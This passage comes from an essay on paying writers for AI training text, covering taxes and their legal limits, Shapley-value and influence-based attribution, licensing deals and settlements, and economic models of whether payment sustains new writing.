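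Governments have sometimes reached back much further. In 2014 Michigan withdrew a method of calculating business tax, effective from 2008, and its courts allowed this. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on profits that American-owned foreign companies had kept abroad since 1986, and a federal appeals court upheld it. But those companies' owners knew their profits might be taxed one day, whereas in 2020 no law indicated that a developer might owe tax on reading the web.

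Congress could avoid most of the retroactivity problem by taxing what developers sell now. A tax on chatbot sales in 2028 would not be retroactive merely because the model had learned from posts written in 2010. A company that had trained a model and then closed would not pay the tax, but any developer still earning money from old writing would.

### Paying in shares

Sanders's proposed tax on half of AI companies' shares would be federal, so the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Commerce Clause tests would not apply. However, the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states in proportion to their populations. Taxes on land and other property are direct. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, and the rule does not cover excises, which are taxes on activities such as selling or doing business.

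If the Sanders tax were direct, it would be unworkable. Dividing $7 trillion among the states by population comes to roughly $20,600 for each of about 340 million people. Mississippi, with 2.9 million residents, would owe about $60 billion, which the government would have to collect from the few AI businesses there.

Supporters would therefore call it an excise on running an AI company. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations' income as an excise on doing business in corporate form, and in 1904 it upheld a tax on sales of shares. Sanders's claim on half of any new shares fits those cases fairly well, since a company can avoid it by not issuing any. The one-time tax on the value of the existing company looks more like a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld the 2017 tax on foreign profits, but the majority said it was not deciding whether Congress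 could tax holdings or wealth. Four justices suggested in separate opinions that Congress cannot tax a gain as income until someone has received it. Axios doubts the bill would survive a constitutional challenge.

The companies would probably also argue that the government was taking their property without compensation. Heavy taxation does not normally count as a taking. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a 20 per cent tax on parking receipts in Pittsburgh, although operators said it wiped out their profits. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, that a price-support programme required them to set aside. The programme was not a tax, which helps Sanders, but his demand for company shares resembles the demand for raisins more closely than it resembles an ordinary tax bill.

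Letting companies pay in cash would make the charge look more like a tax. Somebody would also have to value the companies, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz chose payment in shares largely to avoid.

### How similar taxes have fared

Maryland kept collecting its advertising tax while companies fought it in court. A county judge ruled against the tax in 2022, but the Supreme Court of Maryland (2023) threw out that ruling because the companies had not first used the state's procedure for disputing taxes. The companies paid the tax, claimed refunds and won in August 2026.

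The rulings bind the state only in the cases of Apple, Google and Peacock, and other companies generally have three years from each payment to claim a refund, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026). Maryland said it would appeal. Darien Shanske, a law professor who supports such taxes, called the decision "stupendously flawed", while Richard Pomp, who had testified for the companies, found it "extraordinarily thorough and rigorous". Officials in Illinois, Utah and Washington are studying the decision because their states have passed similar laws, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). A state that taxed AI training could likewise expect to collect the tax for years before knowing whether it could keep the money.

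Other countries' taxes do not have to satisfy American courts, but they can provoke American tariffs. France introduced a 3 per cent tax on large companies' digital revenue in 2019. The United States judged that it discriminated against American firms, announced tariffs of 25 per cent on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, and then suspended them. France kept its tax, and Britain kept its own 2 per cent digital tax when it reached a trade deal with Washington in May 2025.

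Canada's 3 per cent digital services tax applied retroactively from January 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it. India had already dropped its 6 per cent levy on online advertising that April. A foreign levy on AI would also fall mainly on American companies, so whether a country could charge its own fee, as Raghavan and Schneier suggest, would depend on how much trade pressure it could withstand.

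## What a text is worth to a model

Taxes, licences and lawsuits can raise money from AI developers, but none settles how large the sum should be or how to divide it. An equal payment to everyone, as in the AI Dividend, avoids having to decide each person's share. Paying writers for what their work contributed requires working out how much of a model's value comes from text, and then how much of that comes from each text.

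### Three similar blogs

Suppose three people write blogs about repairing bicycles, and the blogs contain much of the same information. A developer trains versions of a model on different combinations of the blogs and puts a dollar value on how well each version answers questions about bicycles. Any one blog is worth $60, any two together are worth $80, and all three together are worth $90.

Together, the three blogs are worth $90 to the developer. If the developer removes one, it loses only $10, because the other two cover nearly everything in it. Researchers call this loss the leave-one-out score. Paying each blogger that amount would cost only $30 in total. Each blog is worth $60 alone, but paying each blogger $60 would cost $180, twice what the blogs are worth together. Dividing the $90 equally would give each blogger $30. The bicycle blogger could therefore claim $10, $30 or $60 from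 the same test results.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general rule for such cases. Imagine that the blogs join the training data one at a time. The first adds $60, the second $20 and the third $10. Across the six possible orders, each blog comes first twice, second twice and third twice, so on average it adds (60 + 20 + 10) ÷ 3, or $30. This average is its Shapley value. For source *i* among *n* sources, the formula is:

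φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *v*(S) is the value of a model trained on a group of sources S, and the sum covers every group that excludes *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The payments add up to the total value, sources that contribute equally get equal payments, a source that adds nothing gets nothing, and a source's payment for two separate uses of the model is the sum of its payments for each.

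Equal shares are right for the three blogs only because they are interchangeable. Suppose instead that two of them give identical advice about gears and the third is about wheels. The advice on gears is worth $40, whether it comes from one blog or both, and the advice on wheels is worth another $40. The leave-one-out score gives the wheel blogger $40 and the gear bloggers nothing, because removing either gear blog alone loses no advice. The Shapley value gives the wheel blogger $40 and the gear bloggers $20 each. But if one gear blogger put a copy of her posts on a second site, the Shapley value would split the $40 for gears three ways, giving her $26.67 and the other gear blogger $13.33.

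All these sums assume that the whole value belongs to the bloggers. If the developer counts as a fourth participant, without whom there is no model, the Shapley values in the original example are $57.50 for the developer and $10.83 for each blogger. If the chip maker also counts as an indispensable participant, the developer and the chip maker get $36 each and the bloggers $6 each. The bloggers' shares change even though their blogs don't, and no experiment on the model can show who should count as a participant.

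### A royalty based on the Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) turned Shapley's rule into a royalty in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. When a customer pays for a picture, Wang and colleagues estimate how likely a model trained on only some owners' work would have been to produce it. That group's value is the logarithm of this probability, minus the logarithm of the probability for a model trained on none of the owners' work. They use these group values to compute each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero, and divide the royalty in proportion. The scheme doesn't fix the share of the payment that the developer keeps, but they suggest calculating it by counting the developer as a participant, as in the bicycle example.

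They tested the scheme on paintings by four artists, logos from four brands, and five collections of text. For the text, they took a small language model trained on general web pages and trained it further on different combinations of medical abstracts, medical articles, Wikipedia, computer code and the proceedings of the European Parliament. They measured how much credit each collection deserved for a medical abstract. The abstracts received the most credit, the medical articles also scored highly, and Wikipedia made a small positive contribution. The parliamentary proceedings had a negative value, probably because much of the collection is not in English.

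These results are sensible, but the scheme did worse on material that none of the participants had supplied. When the researchers requested logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, the scheme split the royalty almost equally among Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. Wang and colleagues count this as a success, because no brand got an undue share. But Starbucks would be paid for a DHL logo, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent.

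Five owners can form 32 combinations, counting the empty one, and each requires its own model. Twenty owners can form 1,048,576. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough material to make a clear difference. Small sources would get tiny shares that might be mostly noise, because training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data can differ by more than one blog would add.

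### Tracing a song to its influences

In *Computational Copyright* (2023, since revised), Deng, Jiang and colleagues propose a royalty system for thousands of songs. They based it on YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and sends the videos' revenue to the music's owners. A generated song contains no recording to detect, so they estimate how much less likely the AI model would have been to write it without each training song.

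Retraining the model once for every song would take far too much computation. Influence functions can estimate, without retraining, how the output would have changed if one song had counted slightly more or less. They rely on the same calculations that adjust a model's parameters during training. Data attribution usually means this kind of estimate.

To check the estimates, the researchers retrained models without various groups of songs and compared the results. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking, their better method scored 0.35 for classical piano music and 0.41 for pop songs. At 0.41, it would put roughly two pairs out of three in the right order, compared with one in two by chance. The estimates are therefore informative, but a songwriter who lost income because of a wrongly ordered pair would have good reason to complain.

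Software that measures how alike two songs sound scored between 0.01 and 0.07 on the pop songs, close to guesswork. Similarity did identify the few most influential songs. Among the rest, some songs strongly influenced the generated music despite sounding nothing like it, and removing them made the model noticeably worse at producing that music. A payment system that looked only for resemblance, as copyright lawyers usually do, would pay nothing to the writers of those songs.

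Even a perfect ranking of training pieces by influence would not determine the payments. Deng and colleagues simulated royalties for 500 generated songs, dividing each song's royalties among the 500 training pieces with the most influence on it. With equal shares, the best-paid 1 per cent of the 28,000 training pieces received 2.6 per cent of the money. When payment fell with rank, so that the tenth piece got a tenth as much as the first, the best-paid 1 per cent received 10.8 per cent. If royalties totalled $1 million, each of the 280 best-paid pieces would receive about $93 on average under the first rule and $386 under the second, with the same estimates of influence.

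### Language models and the single book

Language models learn from far more sources than these experiments included, so researchers take shortcuts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) estimates Shapley values from 64 random orders, using small models in place of the large one. For 20 publishers, that means training at most 1,280 small models instead of more than a million large ones. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) cites simulated markets in which budgets and prices based on such estimates worked well. In one of them, models improved and payments became fairer. However, the designers of a simulation decide what the data is worth to the buyers.

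Sources also affect one another. Adding computer code to a model's training text makes it better at mathematical reasoning, so part of the credit for a solved equation belongs to programmers who never wrote about equations. Other combinations make a model worse. In 2024 Google researchers traced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers through 160 billion tokens of training text, and found that the passages with the most influence on a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. Payments based on influence might therefore go to someone other than the publisher of the fact, whom readers would expect to be paid.

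In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert estimated that a single book changed the model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 per cent, which the company described as no different from noise. Meta concluded that none of the plaintiffs' books had any value as training data on its own.

The expert's figure of 0.06 per cent is an upper limit on one book's effect, not an estimate of it. A novel of 120,000 tokens makes up 0.0000008 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1, and no ordinary test could detect a change that small. If each of a million books raised the scores by 0.06 per cent, together they would raise them 600-fold, which is impossible. So the figure confirms that nobody can measure one book's effect this way, and it is no evidence of what a million books are worth. Meta's argument, applied to the three bicycle blogs, would add up three small losses and ignore the $60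 that the first blog contributed.

### Reading prices off the training recipe

In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* (2026), Weyl and Castro Fernandez accept that methods for valuing each text are impractical and propose pricing kinds of text instead, using two sets of figures that developers already produce. Developers choose what proportion of the training text comes from journalism, books, forums and other sources, and these proportions indicate the sources' relative value. Developers also estimate scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data or computing power. With some economic theory, those formulas indicate how much of the model's total value comes from data.

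Suppose a developer trains a model on a trillion tokens, of which 700 billion come from web pages and 300 billion from books. The developer has only 20 billion tokens of books, so it uses each one 15 times. If writers as a group are due $100 million, $30 million goes to books and $70 million to web pages. A novel of 120,000 tokens earns $180. The bicycle blog, with 400,000 tokens, earns $40.

Paying for text according to its proportion in a developer's training mix would take much less computing than training a million models, and it would reward the kinds of writing that developers find useful. But developers choose those proportions when most text is free. If books became expensive, developers would use fewer of them, and their price under the formula would fall. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that developers can usefully repeat scarce text 15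 to 20 times, and that the best number depends on the amount of text, the computing budget and the size of the model. The same novel could therefore earn a different sum from each model trained on it. Developers rarely publish their proportions, and having to pay by them would give developers a reason to change or misreport them.

Scaling laws leave the total even less certain. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) treats them as a production function, the kind of formula economists use to relate a factory's output to its machines and workers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that performance typically rises with the amount of data raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. In a textbook production function, that power is also the input's share of the income, so if a model earned $10 billion a year, data's share would be between $3 billion and $5 billion. Using Jones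 and Tonetti's guess of 0.06, which is for data in the economy generally, the share would be $600 million.

The textbook rule also fails for anything nonrival. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, a company that doubles its staff doubles its output without needing more data. If it paid its workers everything they added, it would have no income left to pay for data. To pay for data, the company has to pay somebody else less than they add, and a scaling law does not identify who that should be. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also warn that nobody knows whether better test performance leads to higher income.

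Anthropic considered a similar plan in its first year. An internal memo from 2021, which became public through the *Bartz* lawsuit, proposed giving the people who produced the training data a share of a model's profits, like shareholders. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, reports in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) that the memo's author is unknown, but that notes in the margins show Dario Amodei and two senior colleagues took the idea seriously. The group says no AI company has built anything like it, because a company that paid for data would be competing with others that took the same data for free. It wants Congress to let rights holders bargain together without breaking competition law.

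### What developers have paid

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which a federal judge approved on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026).

The $3,000 per book settled claims over copies that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, not over training on them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. American law allows a court to award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that someone has wilfully copied. For 482,000 books, the award could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion, and the two sides settled for $1.5 billion.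 A standard textbook and a forgotten thriller brought in the same amount, whatever Claude had learned from them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) expects authors suing other companies to use $3,000 as a starting point, which is reasonable for piracy but would not help an author whose book the developer had bought.

Authors and publishers will also receive less than $3,000 a book, because the lawyers' fees come out of the fund. Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026) reports that the lawyers first asked for 25 per cent, then 20 per cent, and revised their request again in March 2026. At 20 per cent, the author and publisher would share about $2,500 before other costs. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final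 court approval* (2026).

Licences come closer to a price for training, but they vary considerably. Microsoft paid HarperCollins $5,000 a title for non-fiction. It also paid the academic publisher Taylor & Francis about $10 million, and Wiley earned $23 million from several AI companies. Amazon pays *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year, partly so that its Alexa assistant can summarise articles. News Corp takes part of its $250 million from OpenAI as credit for OpenAI's services, which is worth less than cash to a newspaper that would not otherwise have bought them.

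Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found 73 publicly reported deals, 57 of which did not disclose the amount. The disclosed amounts add up to $677.3 million. Only six deals mention sharing any money with the people who made the material, and the payment is public in only one of those. It was $2,500, the author's half of a HarperCollins fee. This count overlaps with the one by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so the two are not independent evidence, but both show that most of the money stays with the company that signs the contract.

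By early 2024 Reddit had licensing contracts worth $203 million, and Jia and colleagues record that its users received nothing. About 73 million people visited the site each day at the time, so an equal division would have given each of them $2.78. Reddit kept the whole amount because its terms of service allowed it to. It can reasonably say that it pays for the servers and software, and that nobody would have sold a single comment, but its users wrote the comments. Companies without such permission profit too. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) puts the business of reselling scraped content at about $1 billion, very little of which reaches the newsrooms that produced the content.

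These prices reflect bargaining power at least as much as usefulness. A developer can test a collection of text by training small models on it, but the seller cannot easily do the same. He, Yang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* that this reverses the usual problem, in which the seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does. A publisher that doesn't know which of its archives are valuable may sell them all at the same price, and the developer will buy the ones worth more than that. Jia and colleagues propose an independent market that would run such tests and share the results with both sides. They have not built one, and they acknowledge that sellers might tailor their text to the test and that plentiful kinds of text might still sell for very little.

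Developers readily pay people to write text that does not exist yet, since they cannot download it. Mercor, a company that pays doctors, lawyers and other specialists by the hour to write and check training material, had reached annual revenue of about $450 million by September 2025, nine times what News Corp gets from OpenAI in an average year.

### What it would cost to write the text again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what developers would have to pay people to write, from scratch, as much text as a model is trained on. The estimate ignores usefulness and bargaining power. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time for thought or research, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 2,000-word blog post costs about $4 and a 70,000-word novel about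 $150.

They applied this method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For the typical model, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much. Three of the ten companies they examined would have owed more than a year's revenue. By the same method, the 11 trillion words behind Llama 3.1 would cost about $24 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel's method gives a very low estimate of the labour that goes into a text. It values the 40 million words of the fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the edition cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. Kandpal and Raffel chose low figures to avoid being accused of exaggerating.

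But what a text cost to produce does not determine what it is worth to a particular buyer. No developer would pay $24 billion to have the web typed out again, including its spam and repeated news reports. It would commission much less text and choose it more carefully, as developers do through Mercor. The web's authors also wrote for readers, and many had already earned advertising income, a salary or personal satisfaction. And since any number of developers can use the same text, one payment of $24 billion could supply them all. If ten developers shared the cost, each would pay $2.4 billion.

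The result for a single book of 90,000 words depends almost entirely on the method:

| Method | Payment for the book |
|---|---|
| Words at *Britannica*'s actual cost | $72,000 |
| HarperCollins's licence | $5,000, half to the author |
| Anthropic settlement, for a pirated copy | About $3,000 before fees |
| Kandpal and Raffel's typing cost | $193 |
| Equal share per word of a $50 million statutory licence | $0.36 |

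### A total or a cheque

These methods can support a rough estimate of the total value of training text. A loose reading of scaling laws suggests that data accounts for between 6 and 50 per cent of what a model earns, and developers pay enough for new writing to show that they value good text highly. A legislator who set a charge at 5 or 10 per cent of AI revenue could defend it as a cautious estimate, but not as a measurement. If developers disclose their training proportions, legislators could also divide the total between broad kinds of writing, because removing a category as large as books shows up in tests.

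Individual payments are feasible where a flat rate is acceptable. The settlement covering 482,000 books needed a list of titles, a record of who owned each one and a fixed sum, but no measurement of the books' influence on Claude. HarperCollins pays the same way. Collecting societies could do the same for books and journalism, as long as nobody claims that a payment reflects what the model learned from the work.

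A payment to the bicycle blogger is much harder to justify. If a model earned $10 billion a year and developers paid by the word, her 400,000 tokens would bring her $16 under the lowest estimate of data's share and $133 under the highest. A payment based on her blog's influence on the model might be higher or lower, but the error in measuring that influence would probably be larger than the payment. She could still receive money from a fund for independent websites, or the same dividend as everyone else, but nobody could tell her how much of that money her posts had earned.

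## Whether payment brings more writing, and who bears its cost

A developer's payment today cannot increase what the bicycle blogger wrote in 2010, but a fee for next year's posts might determine whether she writes them. Economists call existing writing the stock and the new writing added each year the flow. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, therefore bases the economic case for payment almost entirely on the flow.

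The history of copyright mostly supports him. When Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there began to write more and better operas. When Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 lengthened the protection of works already under copyright, prices rose and authors produced little or nothing extra. This is to be expected, because the 1998 extension gave an American author only income that would arrive more than 50 years after her death.

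In a writer's working life, existing and new work are harder to separate. Many novelists live on the royalties from one book while they write the next, so payment for old work can finance new work. Writers who see developers take existing work without paying also have little reason to expect payment for new work.

### Photographs, questions and crawlers

Most of Peukert's evidence that AI reduces the flow of new work comes from stock-photo sites. He cites four studies, three of which found a fall of about 20 per cent.

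Two studies measure how photographers react when AI is trained on their work. Lin (2024) found that contributors to a platform that had trained AI on their material produced 21 per cent less, while output on a comparison platform stayed level. Peukert and four colleagues studied Unsplash, where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. Unsplash released some of the pictures for commercial AI research. After image generators reached the public in August 2022, uploads by photographers whose work was in the release fell by about 21 per cent relative to uploads by photographers whose work was not. New pictures also became less novel and less varied.

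The other two studies measure how photographers react to AI pictures as competitors. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the number of non-AI images fell by about 20 per cent after a platform let people upload AI-generated ones. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a rival that banned it.

A fee for training addresses the first kind of complaint better than the second. A photographer who gives up because customers prefer AI pictures needs her customers back, or enough money to do without them. The rise on the rival platform suggests that some photographers moved instead of stopping, in which case the total supply fell by less than 20 per cent. Unsplash's photographers were already giving their pictures away, so lost sales alone cannot explain their reaction. Peukert accepts that none of the studies can identify the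 motive. Some photographers may have wanted to be asked for permission, and a small payment would not satisfy them.

The best-known evidence about text comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then weak. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

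Some of that fall does no harm, since people don't need to keep explaining how to sort a list if a chatbot can do it. The harm comes from losing questions about new software, because the answers no longer appear where other people and later models can read them. The site never paid anyone for asking or answering, so its decline is weak evidence about whether money would reverse it. Studies of blood donors and volunteers have found that payment can weaken the wish to help. But Peukert cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect it to pay better.

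Publishers have reacted by shutting out crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In June 2025 the chief executive of Cloudflare, which sells tools that block crawlers, said that Google was fetching 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher, up from two a decade earlier. He put the ratio at 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), an audit of 14,000 websites, found that within a year, notices to crawlers had put more than 28 per cent of the best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used training collection, off limits.

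Blocking crawlers doesn't reduce the amount of writing, since people can still open the page. Payment could also reverse this loss of access faster than any other, because a publisher that accepts an offer can let the crawler back in the next day.

The evidence that chatbots take readers from publishers is less settled than publishers suggest. The Pew Research Center found that Google users were about half as likely to click a link when an AI summary appeared, but searches that produce a summary may differ in other ways from those that don't. Peukert and three colleagues compared American news sites with European ones before Google introduced its summaries in Europe, and found that overall traffic held steady. When ChatGPT began to include links in its answers, visits to news sites rose, though readers opened fewer pages each time. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026)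 cites a newer field experiment in which Google's summaries did divert readers from publishers. That experiment deserves more weight than the comparison of American and European sites, but one experiment on search does not settle the question for books or blogs.

None of these studies counts novels, news reports or blog posts, so any claim that AI has cut writing by a fifth relies on a figure for photographers.

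### Keeping the stock fresh

Peukert built an economic model to compare ways of paying for the flow of new writing. He assumes that training data goes stale. Suppose a chatbot has learned bicycle repair from 1,000 posts, and 1.5 per cent of them lose their usefulness every month as manufacturers change their designs. Half would be stale in a little under four years. Bloggers must publish 15 new posts a month to make up for the loss. If they publish only 12, the maintenance ratio is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8. Above 15 the ratio stays at 1, because Peukert assumes that extra posts add nothing.

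The value of the chatbot to its users is then:

value = (share of the stock available)^γ × stock × (maintenance ratio)^m

Peukert sets *m* at 0.5 for most of his results, so a ratio of 0.8 multiplies the value by 0.89. The benefit to users falls further, by about 20 per cent, because people use the chatbot less and get less from each use. He sets γ at 2.88, which means missing works do a lot of harm to the model. If some kinds of work disappear from the training data, the model becomes worse at those subjects even though it has plenty of text on others.

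The government can restore the flow of posts with a royalty on AI companies' sales. A collecting society takes 10 per cent for its costs and uses the rest to pay for the three missing posts. The best rate is the lowest one that brings the flow back to 15, since a higher rate only raises prices. A regulator who can't set that rate exactly should err on the high side, because a slightly excessive royalty does little damage, while one that is too low leaves posts unwritten and makes the chatbot worse.

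Peukert estimated the yearly benefit to society under several policies, in billions of dollars:

| Policy | Total | Users | Creators, after costs | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 98.8 | 96.7 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 32.2 | 3.8 |
| Free exception for training | 79.8 | nearly all | 0 | 0 |
| Free exception with opt-out | 73.9 | nearly all | 0 | 0 |
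| Licensing on the best terms for creators | 63.6 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 5.0 |

AI companies get the small remainder. A free exception does worse than a statutory licence because the flow of new works never recovers. An opt-out does worse still, because it removes works and pays nobody. Peukert took the opt-out rate from a study of the LAION image dataset, where about 2% of rights holders had opted out. Most of them were stock-photo companies, so the dataset lost whole kinds of picture.

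The fourth column gives authors a reason to be cautious about the first row. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and spend about $2.2 billion making the extra works, which leaves $3 million for all of them together. Peukert calls this making creators whole. In a licensing market they would keep $32.2 billion, so an author could reasonably prefer that market in her own interest. The statutory licence has the higher total because Peukert counts a dollar as equally valuable whoever gets it, and users gain nearly $42 billion from lower prices and better AI.

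The royalty is "modest" only compared with what users gain. Creators' royalties come to about $2.4 billion before the collecting society's costs, and the AI companies keep $2.3 billion, so the royalty takes roughly half of sales. The price of AI roughly doubles under Peukert's formulas. Use falls by only about 1 per cent, because in 2025 people were paying a tiny fraction of what AI was worth to them.

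That part of the calculation is already out of date. Peukert assumed annual US sales of about $2.25 billion, which he worked out from OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $12 billion. Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown far beyond that. If US sales were $20 billion, a royalty of 12 per cent would raise the same sum, and users would hardly notice it.

His estimate of what new works cost is a more serious weakness. He had no figure for writing, so he used an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 prices. Just typing a novel costs about $150 on Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low assumptions. He also sets the stock of works at about 404 units, which is the same number as the highest price in dollars on his demand curve, not a count of real works. So the $2.2 billion is no guide to how much money writers need.

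The ranking depends on how much each work costs to make. Replacing the lost works costs $2.2 billion and leaves society $19 billion better off than a free exception does. If each work cost ten times as much to make, replacing them would cost about $22 billion, and a free exception would be better for society. Peukert warns that his figures are illustrations, not policy advice, and has published an online tool that lets readers change them. He also finds that the best royalty can fall to almost zero if collecting societies are expensive or AI companies face little competition.

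### Paid for data, but without customers

Peukert assumes that paying creators leads them to produce new work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how payment affects creators' existing sales. It models a platform that sells two photographers' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on both. One photographer is better, but the platform charges the same price for both photographers' pictures. Customers choose whichever pictures suit their taste and budget, or buy nothing. The photographers get a share of the income from their own pictures and can leave, taking their training data with them.

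The figures below use their paper's example, in which photographers get 30 per cent. I chose a scale of 1,000 customers and $100 per unit of value.

| | Before AI | AI, photographers unpaid for training | AI, photographers paid for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better photographer | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | none | 602 | 925 |
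| Price of a photographer's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $1,030 | $520 | $7,630 |
| Better photographer's income | $3,510 | $3,670 | $9,040 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in the last two columns, which differ only in the platform's reason for keeping the photographers in business. Without payment for training, the weaker photographer earns $520 from her pictures, which just covers the cost of staying on the platform. The platform would like to move her customers to the AI, because it keeps all of the $55 from an AI picture and only 70 per cent of the $35.10 from hers. But if she lost any more sales she would leave, and an AI trained on one photographer's work would be much less attractive. So the platform holds down the price of photographers' pictures to protect her sales.

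Once the photographers share the AI's income, the weaker photographer stays even though she sells nothing. The platform raises the price of human pictures to $62.50, and nearly everyone buys from the AI. As AI improves, the better photographer loses her last customers too, and both earn money only from payments for their data.

Both photographers are much better off financially. Customers are worse off, because they had been getting human pictures for less than they were willing to pay, while the platform charges AI users the full value of what they get. The platform's income in this example also falls, from about $42,900 to $38,900, so it would pay the photographers only if a law required it. Total benefit still rises, because the AI can match each customer's taste exactly.

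Luo and colleagues find that splitting the payment equally keeps the weaker photographer on the platform even when her pictures add very little to the AI's quality. Splitting it by contribution might not cover her costs. If instructing the AI to produce the right picture takes a lot of effort, she may win some customers back.

This fits Shutterstock, which sells contributors' pictures and AI images side by side, but it fits the bicycle blogger badly, because OpenAI doesn't sell or price her posts and she can't remove old ones from a model that has already learned from them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if developers kept permanent rights to the photographs, the platform would have less reason to protect the photographers' sales even without payment. The two photographers in their model also never decide whether to take more pictures, so it can't show whether payment would sustain new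 work.

The model does include a danger that applies to writers. A novelist can be paid well for her training data and still lose her readers. The payment may be enough if she writes for money, but if she writes to be read, even a larger payment may not keep her writing, and Peukert's royalty would then lead to fewer new books than he expects.

### Which writers to pay

Giving every writer the same fee per word also spends money on people who would have written anyway. A proposal in recent American legal scholarship would require a licence only for work that passes three tests. The work must have demonstrable value for training. Its producer must be so close to breaking even that, without payment, it would make sense to stop publishing or put up a paywall. And voluntary deals must have failed because the parties are too numerous, too unequal or too costly to bring together.

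Most writing fails the second test. Universities pay professors whether or not anyone licenses their articles, volunteers write Wikipedia for reasons other than money, and government agencies publish because the law requires it. A large newspaper has subscribers and advertisers, and can negotiate for itself. The proposal would leave all of these under ordinary fair use. It calls for monitoring publishers whose income is starting to fall and offering a standard licence to those already in danger. The licence would set a minimum price, which a writer could accept or ignore.

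The bicycle blogger passes the second test if chatbots have taken most of her advertising income, and the third because no developer will ever negotiate with her. The first is harder for her to pass because no experiment can detect what one blog adds to a model, so officials would have to judge independent repair blogs as a group. They would also have to know which publishers were about to stop publishing, and every publisher would have a reason to claim that it was. Checking the accounts of thousands of bloggers could cost more than the bloggers would receive from the licences.

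The proposal is a way to buy new writing cheaply, but people who think developers owe writers a debt will find it unfair. It pays a blogger who is ready to quit but not one who loves her subject enough to write at a loss.

Payment can also favor typical writers over original ones. In a model by Dai and colleagues, strong copyright does not fix this, even if bargaining costs nothing. A few large AI companies buy from very many writers, so they can pay less than it would take to get the best work. The shortfall is largest for the most original writers, because the companies want text that is typical of what most people produce. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty".

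They add that a good AI model can make the next model's training data worse, because writers lean on it more and their work becomes more alike. In their theory, this happens even if the developer keeps buying new human writing. They propose an intermediary that would bargain for all writers and pay more to those who contribute something unusual. Their calculation assumes that the intermediary knows how much each writer contributes and acts in the writers' interests. A real collecting society would know much less, and Peukert cites evidence that publishers and a few stars have taken most of the money from copyright.

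### How much of a fee reaches customers

Pass-through is the share of a fee that companies recover from customers by raising prices. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $10 a month to supply, and the government charges developers $2 a month for each subscriber. If many developers sell equally good chatbots, competition has already pushed the price down to $10, so the price rises to $12 and customers pay the whole fee.

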